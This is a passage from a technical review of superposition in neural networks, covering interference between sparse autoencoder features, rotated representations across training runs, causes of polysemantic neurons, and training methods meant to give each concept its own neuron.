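The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i, nᵢ is the squared length of its direction, and κ is the kurtosis, which is high for features that are usually near 0 and occasionally large. The last sum is the penalty for cross-talk, which is 0 for a feature with its own dimension and 2nᵢ² for a feature with half a dimension.

The best solution gives whole dimensions to the most important features and none to the least important. Features in between, with vᵢ between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, share dimensions. The value of λ depends on how many dimensions are available. If κ is 3 or less, no feature shares a dimension. This agrees with the toy models described earlier, in which rare features were more likely to overlap.

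Capacity cannot be interpreted as a squared correlation when features are correlated. In the earlier example, "December" and "Christmas" always occurred together and shared one dimension. Each has a capacity of 0.5, which would imply that half of the variance in its reading was error, but both readings were perfect. Capacity depends only on the geometry, which is the same whether the words always occur together or never do.

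The directions alone also don't determine how large the errors are, because the same directions can be read out with different weights. Shi and colleagues work out the errors for uncorrelated features with mean 0 and equal variance. For five features in a pentagon, readouts along the feature directions have a total squared error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature. Multiplying every reading by 0.4 leaves the directions unchanged but lowers the error to 3 times the variance, the lowest possible for a linear readout.

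### Effective interference

In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (September 2026), Costa and Tolooshams combine geometry with how the features are used. For a sparse autoencoder with directions dᵢ of length 1 and strengths zᵢ, and leaving aside the constant, the squared length of the reconstruction ĥ is

‖ĥ‖² = Σ zᵢ² + Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) zᵢzⱼ, where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features

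The terms zᵢ² are what each feature would contribute alone, and the other terms exist only because directions overlap. The effective interference I of a pair is the average of its term (dᵢ · dⱼ) zᵢzⱼ over all inputs. The product zᵢzⱼ is 0 unless both features are active, so its average is the probability that both are active times its average when they are. This gives

I = ρπM

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, π is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

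Two pairs of features show how this can reverse a ranking by angle.

| Pair | ρ | π | M | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap, rarely active together | 0.6 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Small overlap, often active together | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |

The rare pair overlaps 12 times as much as the frequent pair by cosine similarity, but the frequent pair interacts about 17 times as much as the rare one by effective interference. Which ranking matters depends on the purpose. When both features in a pair are active, their interaction is 0.6 for the rare pair and 0.05 for the frequent pair, so someone worried about rare but serious errors should look at the three factors separately.

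Most pairs of features in a large dictionary are almost never active together. If 40 of 16,384 features are active on each token, the average pair is active together on (40 × 39)/(16,384 × 16,383) of tokens, or about six in a million. The average angle over all pairs therefore mostly describes overlaps that rarely have any effect. Effective interference ranks pairs in the same order as cosine similarity only if the average of zᵢzⱼ is the same for every pair.

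Since strengths are never negative, I has the same sign as ρ. If it is positive, the two features reinforce each other and make the reconstruction longer than perpendicular directions would. If it is negative, they partly cancel out. Costa and Tolooshams call these cases constructive and destructive, but the words do not mean good and bad. The squared error of the reconstruction is

‖ĥ − h‖² = ‖ĥ‖² − 2h · ĥ + ‖h‖²

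so it also depends on how well ĥ lines up with the original activity h. Reinforcement helps if the reconstruction would otherwise be too short and does harm if it would be too long.

### Cross-talk from decoder to encoder

Effective interference is symmetric, but cross-talk in a reading need not be. An autoencoder reads feature i with encoder weights uᵢ, which can differ from the decoder direction dᵢ. Substituting the reconstruction into the encoder splits the reading of an active feature into

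zᵢ = (uᵢ · dᵢ)zᵢ + Σ (uᵢ · dⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ + uᵢ · r, where the sum runs over every feature j other than i

Here bᵢ is the bias and r is the part of the activity that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. The dot product uᵢ · dⱼ is the amount of feature j that enters the reading of feature i. The reverse effect, uⱼ · dᵢ, can be different or zero. Because both sides of the equation must be equal, an autoencoder with cross-talk has to compensate for it.

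Two features with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The table shows four encoders' readings of feature 1 when each feature present has a strength of 1.

| Encoder for feature 1 | Both present | Only 1 present | Only 2 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as d₁ | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Same direction, bias of −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Same direction, multiplied by 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
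| Separate direction (1, −0.75) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A bias or a smaller multiplier can correct the average cross-talk when both features are present, but the reading is wrong when feature 1 occurs alone. A separate encoder direction gives the correct reading in all three cases, even though d₁ and d₂ overlap by 0.6. With more features than dimensions, no single set of encoder weights can give correct readings for every combination of active features.

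An autoencoder whose encoder must use the decoder's own directions, with no bias or multiplier, can also learn perpendicular directions for features that are active together. Costa and Tolooshams prove that, for two active features, a small training step reduces the overlap between them, except in a few special cases. Training does not directly reduce the overlap between features that are never active together.

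### What the sparse autoencoders did

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on four common types of sparse autoencoder. They trained each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and roughly 40 active per token. They began with the restricted version and then allowed a bias, a multiplier, both, or a separate encoder.

In the restricted version, the total squared overlap between directions rose during training, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. The autoencoders were separating the features that were often active together and letting the others overlap. A researcher who looked only at angles would have wrongly concluded that interference was getting worse.

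The less restricted versions kept more positive overlap between features that were often active together. In versions with a bias, the learned bias closely matched the average cross-talk it had to cancel, and the learned multipliers were also close to their predicted values. In versions with separate encoders, the decoder directions of features that were often active together overlapped positively, but the cross-talk terms uᵢ · dⱼ stayed near 0.

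With separate encoders, interference came to about 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction when positive and negative terms were both counted as positive, and about 15–25% after they cancelled. In the restricted versions, the positive and negative terms nearly cancelled out, so a small total can hide many strong interactions. Separate encoders also reconstructed the layer better. In one type of autoencoder, the share of variance left unexplained fell from 11.8% to 8.3%. Higher effective interference therefore accompanied better reconstruction, so it does not measure how bad a dictionary is.

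The pattern was similar for autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, all with separate encoders, generally had even higher effective interference. Their training differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference caused this.

All these numbers depend on the dictionary. When Costa and Tolooshams retrained their autoencoders with different random starting points and data orders, the overall trends were stable but the features changed. In the most consistent type of autoencoder, only 25% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in another run, and in the least consistent type only 3% did. A score for a particular pair of features may have no equivalent in the next run.

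Splitting a feature also changes the score. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on 10% of inputs, and a second dictionary replaces it with two identical features of strength 0.5. The reconstruction is the same, with an average squared length of 0.1. The single feature contributes all of this on its own, while the two copies contribute 0.025 each and the remaining 0.05 counts as constructive interference. The figure of 40–50% therefore describes how the autoencoders divide up Pythia's activity, and does not mean that half of that activity is cross-talk between concepts.

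### Why none of the scores shows a causal effect

The scores describe when neurons and features are active and where their directions point. A causal effect also depends on what later layers do with the activity. For a small change of δ in the strength of feature j, the change in an output is approximately

δ (g · dⱼ)

where g lists how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the layer. None of the scores contains g. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.6 both have no effect, to this approximation, if g is perpendicular to both. Two perpendicular features can both affect the same output if g lies partly along each of them. The theorem by Miller and colleagues does refer to outputs, but only through the matrix A, which one has to know separately.

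A neuron that responds selectively may still have little effect on the model, as with the French neuron in the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues tested. The same can be true of many overlapping features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which a sparse autoencoder had a cluster of 593 features around one direction along which a model's activity varied strongly. Replacing the activity along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output.

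Separability scores can still help predict the results of interventions. Fereidouni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between separability and how selectively partial suppression removed a concept, across two language models, their sparse autoencoders and five datasets. The comparison mixes neurons with autoencoder features, which also differ in other ways, so the correlation does not show that separability itself made suppression more selective. The correlation is also between layer averages, so it cannot predict the effect of changing a particular neuron.

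## Whether more neurons or different training would give each concept its own neuron

Measuring overlap between concepts in a trained network doesn't show what caused it. The cause determines whether a wider network, or one trained differently, would have less overlap.

If concepts share neurons only because neurons are scarce, the sharing should stop in a network with enough neurons for every concept. If shared neurons instead reflect how concepts are related, related concepts should still share neurons in such a network, while unrelated ones should separate. The view that some neurons represent a single concept makes no firm prediction about the other neurons. Polysemantic neurons could also arise for reasons other than a shortage of neurons or a relation between concepts.

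| Explanation | Effect of adding neurons | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Sharing stops once there are enough neurons | Count the concepts that can be read from the layer and compare the count with its dimensions |
| Perpendicular directions, rotated away from the neurons' axes | None | Look for a rotation after which each axis responds to one concept |
| Chance at the start of training | Sharing declines gradually | Retrain from other random weights and see whether the same concepts share |
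| The observer divided one concept into several | None | Look for one description that predicts the neuron's activity on new inputs |

The last explanation applies to a neuron for pets tested only with dogs and cats, and to the neurons for word forms that Ait Hou and Hwa studied.

### Two concepts rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, cat and car. In the local scheme, cat has the direction (1, 0) and car has (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for cat and (−0.71, 0.71) for car. Readouts along these directions give the following results.

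| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for cat | Reading for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons now respond to both concepts, and neuron 2 has the same activation for a cat as for a car. But the two concepts' directions have a dot product of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so every reading is still correct. Adding neurons would not give each concept its own neuron, because the layer already has as many neurons as concepts.

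Adding a ReLU to each neuron changes this, because it turns the −0.71 for a car into 0. The same readouts then give 0.5 for both concepts when only a car is present. Different readout weights can correct this case, but they give two cars and no cat when a cat and a car are both present. A bias that keeps both sums positive would avoid the problem. Without such a bias, the rotation reduces accuracy, so training can reduce the error by aligning concepts with neurons.

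Some computations favour rotated axes all the same. A network that has to multiply two quantities can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

with some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Apart from their length, these are the axes for x and y turned by 45 degrees. Someone who varied x and y separately would call the neurons polysemantic, although "x + y" and "x − y" describe them exactly. Here the rotation and the observer's choice of concepts are two accounts of the same fact.

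### Rotation between independently trained models

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to align two separately trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The method can rotate the running total to which the layers add their results in any way, but it can only reorder the neurons inside a layer. So if axes are arbitrary anywhere, they should be arbitrary in the running total.

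In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting weights. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's residual stream, the 512-dimensional running total that each layer adds to, and then applied it to the other copies. From the second block of layers onward, the explained variance was negative, which means the autoencoder reconstructed the other copies' activity less accurately than always guessing the average would.

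McCann then looked for the rotation R that brings one copy's activity H₂ as close as possible to the other's, H₁:

minimise ‖H₁ − H₂R‖², where RᵀR is the identity matrix

After this one rotation, the same autoencoder explained between 85% and 99% of the variance, nearly as much as on its own model.

The rotations looked random. A random rotation in d dimensions has an expected distance of about √(2d) from no rotation, which is 32.0 for 512 dimensions, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. This figure alone does not rule out that the models had the same axes in a different order, because a random reordering has almost the same distance. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, reports a better check. The nearest reordering was still 29.6 away from the measured rotation, about as far as expected for a random rotation.

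It is less certain that the copies had learned the same concepts. In a control, random noise with the right averages and correlations also scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so a high score after rotation mainly shows that the overall shape of the activity matches. McCann also found that the dictionaries of different copies matched before any rotation, with a mean best cosine similarity above 0.9, although a random rotation should have destroyed this match. The dictionaries may have matched because the autoencoders started from similar directions that hardly changed during training. Shi and colleagues mention experiments in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their starting values still did well on several standard tests.

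The axes are not completely arbitrary either. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models on 627 sentences. They paired each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the models' own axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons. They also matched human brain recordings better than rotated axes, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did better still, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

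Adam, a common training method, scales each weight's update separately, which may pull concepts slightly towards the axes. McCann's tests could easily miss such a weak preference, because they check whether a rotation as a whole looks random. Together, the two results suggest that rotation explains most of the polysemanticity of coordinates in the running total, at least in small models.

They show much less about neurons with an activation function. Two older studies of such neurons in image classifiers used different baselines, so their results can both be true even though they seem to conflict. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the neurons of two trained networks generally matched less well than those of two untrained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the neurons of trained networks matched better than they did after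 the same networks' axes were rotated. The first study also found that the networks' own axes mattered, since its attempts to make the networks work equally well with rotated axes failed.

### Chance at the start of training

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are plenty of them. Their network resembles the toy model of superposition but has n features and at least as many neurons, m. Training minimises the sum, over all features i, of

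(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σ |wᵢₖ|

where j runs over the other features and k over the neurons. The first term gives each feature a direction of length 1, and the second penalises positive overlap. The third penalises the absolute size of the weights, which favours placing each feature on a single neuron.

At first, the overlap term has little effect. Each of a feature's weights grows in proportion to its size and shrinks at the constant rate λ, so weights above λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) grow and the rest fall towards 0. This threshold rises as ‖wᵢ‖ approaches 1. Eventually only one neuron has a nonzero weight for the feature, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

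Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features overlap positively and the stronger one drives the other out. If the signs differ, the overlap is negative, the ReLU removes the cross-talk, and both features stay. This happens to half of such pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n² / 4m

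For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The networks that Lecomte and colleagues trained across this range followed it fairly closely. A layer would need more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, for the expected number of polysemantic neurons to fall below one.

The inputs in these experiments contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If two features with opposite weights occurred together, they would cancel out, and training would then tend to separate them. Chance should therefore matter most for concepts that rarely occur together. These are also the concepts that can share a neuron with the least error when neurons are scarce, so retraining the network distinguishes chance from scarcity better than looking at which concepts share. Gong and colleagues found the same pairs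 of interfering features again in much larger models, which is hard to explain by chance at the start of training alone.

### Softmax linear units

Other researchers have changed the network or its training so that dedicated neurons become the easier solution. In an early attempt, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function of a language model with one that makes neurons compete:

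SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ), where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer

An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, as about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This preserves most of the signal for a concept with its own neuron and nearly eliminates the signal for one spread over many neurons.

To test the effect, the researchers looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the standard version and about 60% in the modified version. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, that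 is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

The new function alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. But this step also undoes the suppression. The new function shrinks a concept spread over two of four neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0), to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and LayerNorm turns both versions into (1, 1, −1, −1). Concepts without their own neuron could therefore survive as small activations, and a researcher who looks only at strong activations would miss them. For one neuron that seemed to detect "left" and "right", weak activations after the LayerNorm were much more likely than strong ones to come from unrelated text.

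Elhage and colleagues take the lost and recovered performance as circumstantial evidence that networks need to store more concepts than they have neurons. If concepts had only been rotated relative to the neurons, or had shared neurons by chance, giving them their own neurons should have reduced performance very little. However, LayerNorm also makes training easier in other ways, which is why the researchers first added it. They later lost confidence in their measure too, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones.

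### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A concept spread over many neurons needs many connections, so this restriction discourages the model from spreading concepts that way.

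For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in it detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Only some nodes in this circuit kept a single meaning across all the training text. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

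Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Part of the extra computation comes from using hardware and training methods that suit dense networks, so the figure does not measure how much computation dedicated neurons themselves require.

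Widening the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives a better clue. Both ability and interpretability improved, as expected if the narrower models had too few neurons. But each neuron in the wider models also had fewer connections, which alone could have made the circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues leave open whether still wider models would lose the remaining polysemanticity or whether a little sharing of neurons is always useful.

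Weight-sparse training may make individual connections interpretable, as well as circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

A small circuit can still misdescribe the model. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on short stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly so on two of three tasks. Drori also searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The search had evidently assembled a circuit for something the model does not do.

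Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was positive for men's names in the full model and negative for women's names in the circuit. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also gives the right answer. The full model was not relying on this shortcut, since it was right for 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender. Many of the circuits did rely on it and were almost always wrong on such sentences.

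Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. The circuits may also have been less faithful because Drori's version set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Either way, a small circuit is weak evidence that each of its neurons has one meaning. The checks against the whole training text are more relevant, and their results were mixed.

### Training for robustness

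A network that is short of neurons can also store fewer concepts. This seems to happen in adversarial training, where a network learns from inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Gorton and Lewis had found that such training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) looked for the reason in the toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Half of the training loss came from normal inputs and half from altered ones. The alterations were a tenth as long as the average input.

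Across four levels of sparsity between 78% and 90%, a network with adversarial training dropped more features than one with ordinary training. Elimadi then strengthened 30 features by multiplying them by 6 and weakened 70 by multiplying them by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

Overlap fell along with the number of features, which favours the explanation based on too few dimensions. For directions of equal length, the Welch lower bound on the mean squared overlap falls from 0.040 for 100 features to 0.017 for 30. It stays above 0 because 30 features still exceed 20 dimensions. The network's output also no longer carried any information about the other 70 features.

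The result is sharp partly because of the experiment's design. At 90% sparsity, about three strong features are active at once, so an alteration has a length of nearly 1, more than four times the greatest strength of a weak feature. Ignoring a weak feature also adds little to the squared error. Real concepts probably don't fall into two groups this distinct, and Elimadi has not tested the explanation on real models. Dropping ten more features would not give each of the remaining 20 its own neuron either, because the middle layer has no activation function and perpendicular features could still lie at any angle to the axes.

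## Whether finding the right features removes the cross-talk

Researchers can look for better units than neurons without retraining the network. Elhage and colleagues suppose that a trained network is a noisy simulation of a larger one. If so, a large enough dictionary of features should recover the larger network's neurons as directions, and the weights between those directions should show how the larger network computes. Fereidouni and colleagues found that the features of sparse autoencoders separate concepts better than neurons do. To remove cross-talk, however, each concept would also need a single feature, and each weight between two features would have to reflect a connection that the network uses.

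Researchers have no list of a trained network's features to check a dictionary against, so they test the dictionary indirectly. For example, they score descriptions of its features, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can do well on this test even if the network does not use it.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits a concept into more features. A small dictionary might have one feature for words that start with L, while a larger one may have several that each cover some of those words. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, detect this feature splitting with the kind of sparse probe that Gurnee and colleagues used on neurons. They count a split when one more feature raises the probe's F1 by more than a set threshold. In autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, a second feature clearly improved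 the probe for L but hardly changed the one for N. Splitting was more common in autoencoders with fewer active features.

It is unclear where splitting features would stop. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention earlier work in which a second autoencoder split the features of the first into more specific ones.

Absorption is a related problem, in which a general feature is inactive on some of its own examples because a more specific feature is active instead. The penalty on active features encourages this. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" and "lion" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and adds both for the word "lion". A dictionary with these two features needs a strength of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single feature that points halfway between them can reproduce the same activity with a strength of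 1.41, so training favours it. The feature for L is then active on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion". The new "lion" feature also overlaps with the L feature by 0.71, although the network's directions for the two concepts did not overlap.

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders. So enlarging the dictionary, which was supposed to bring it closer to one feature per concept, can make absorption worse.

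In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined what such features respond to in 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. This feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so "B near the start" would describe it better. In one autoencoder, the feature for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. The "st" feature also responded to "estanding", which does not start with S. About half of the tokens that activated absorbing features did not start with the relevant letter. Some absorption may therefore be ordinary overlap between two of the model's own concepts, neither of which matches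 the human one.

### Combining several features

A feature that is too broad by itself can still help identify a concept. If one feature is active for animals and vehicles and another for animals and plants, an input that activates both probably contains an animal. Zhang and colleagues treat such an intersection, the set of inputs that activate all the chosen features, as a unit of its own.

They tested this on artificial concepts, each a cluster of points in a plane. In an autoencoder with a ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a straight line. No single line can isolate a cluster with neighbours all around it, but several lines together can enclose it. For one such cluster, the best single feature had an F1 of 0.405, and the intersection of seven features reached 0.887. An intersection can isolate a concept exactly only if no other points lie inside the smallest convex region that contains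 the concept, so it cannot exactly isolate a ring-shaped concept that surrounds another.

The researchers then used photographs of ten kinds of object, and restaurant and shop reviews rated from one to five stars. With a ReLU, 13 of the 15 concepts were easiest to identify from several features. For tench, a kind of fish, using five features raised the F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. But when the researchers also tried Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features on each input, a single Top-K feature best identified 12 of the 15 concepts. Whether such a feature is active depends on how strong the other features are, so a feature that looks like a dedicated unit may still rely on the rest of the dictionary to identify its concept.

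In Gemma-2-2B, the features for ancient names and for outdated words were both active on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". A simple rule described 31% of the intersections between features well, but others had no apparent meaning even though their features were often active together.

If each concept can be described by a combination of up to three features, 100 features allow 166,750 descriptions instead of 100. But this is a distributed representation again, and it brings back the errors of the four-neuron layer. A picture with a vehicle and a plant would activate both features from the first example and produce a false reading for an animal. Each photograph and review had only one label, so these tests barely cover cases where several concepts occur together.

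### Whether another run finds the same features

If a dictionary recovers the network's own units, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and after nine runs, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others.

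The runs agreed less on features when the dictionaries were larger. Some features that appeared in only one run were easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a layer's activity, but not a list of the features the model really uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. The researchers trained 96 Top-K autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The dictionaries were smaller than those for Llama, and the researchers compared only decoder directions, which makes a match easier.

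The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them barely worsened the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Many unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Longer training did not eliminate the unstable features, and their share levelled off at about 8%.

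The features changed from run to run, but together they occupied nearly the same part of the layer's space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders almost always recovered the other 80, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. With so many features in two dimensions, different sets of directions describe the activity about equally well, and the starting weights determine which set an autoencoder finds. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

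Stable features are better candidates for the network's own units, but stability doesn't prove that they are. Training favors absorbing "starts with L" into "lion" in every run, so the same mistake can recur.

### Autoencoders held near random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders could recover features from data built with features they had chosen. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each input and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The autoencoders therefore did worst on the rare features, which are the ones that are supposed to need superposition and for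 which a dictionary would be most useful.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9% of them. Another type recovered only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have been found.

For language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in some, and the encoder weights in others. In a third group, they let the decoder directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table gives the main comparison.

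| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test edits a model's activity so that, for example, it places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

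These autoencoders could still learn a great deal while staying near their random starting directions. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in this layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

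The gaps were larger in a stricter comparison, where the decoder directions stayed completely random. These autoencoders explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained ones, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74. They did about as well only in probing, where both kinds scored 0.70 in one comparison. With 73,728 features to choose from, a probe can find one that matches a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and do not reject sparse autoencoders themselves.

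Comparing features across training runs can reveal a failure that testing their descriptions does not. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many of the features still had descriptions that predicted their activity well, but hardly any reappeared from run to run.

### Why the connections overlap too

Even a perfect dictionary would leave cross-talk in the weights. Features in different parts of a network often communicate through a running total with far fewer dimensions than there are features. If feature j writes to the total along the direction dⱼ and feature i reads from it with the weights uᵢ, the virtual weight from j to i is

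Vᵢⱼ = uᵢ · dⱼ

Suppose "wheel" has a virtual weight of 1 to "car", and the direction for "coin" overlaps with the direction for "wheel" by 0.3. If the rest of the "coin" direction contributes nothing to "car", then "coin" has a virtual weight of 0.3 to "car", even though a coin is not evidence of a car.

Training could adjust how "car" reads the total so that this weight becomes 0, but it cannot do this for every pair. A table of virtual weights that passes through m dimensions has a rank of at most m, so every row is a weighted sum of the same m rows. If the computation needs a table of higher rank, some weights must be wrong. These errors would remain even if researchers knew every feature exactly.

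Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrate this with the toy model described earlier, using 100 features, 20 dimensions and inputs on which each feature is active 2% of the time. The table WᵀW now gives the virtual weight from each input feature to each output feature. The ideal circuit passes each feature only to its own output, so its table has 100 weights of 1 and 9,900 weights of 0. WᵀW cannot equal this table, which has rank 100, because the rank of WᵀW is at most 20. If all 100 directions have length 1, the Welch bound puts the root mean square of the 9,900 weights between different features at 0.2 or more.

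The researchers trained the model again from a different random seed and plotted each virtual weight against its counterpart in the first model. The weights from a feature to itself were clearly positive in both models, while the other weights were unrelated across the two. The researchers had stopped training early because the results looked more like those from a language model. After full training, the weights from a feature to itself agreed perfectly, and the others became more structured but still did not agree.

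Ignoring the small weights would work in this example, but not in general. In a second toy model, which compresses a more complicated circuit with 128 features into 16 dimensions, some interference weights were as large as real ones.

The note defines an interference weight in two ways. One treats every observed weight as a sum:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

The second definition classifies each weight as a whole, counting it as interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. A weight of 0.8 that should have been 1 contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition, but the second counts it as a real weight because removing it would raise the loss. Both definitions take a lot of work to apply, though the second doesn't require knowing the ideal circuit. The researchers describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence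 in it.

### One wrong connection in a language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and computer code. Its residual stream, the running total that its components add to, has 256 dimensions. They replaced the model's polysemantic neurons with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then multiplied the model's matrices together so that each pair of connected units had its own weight. The input units are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the output units are the same 4,096 tokens.

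| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output, directly | 21.0 million |
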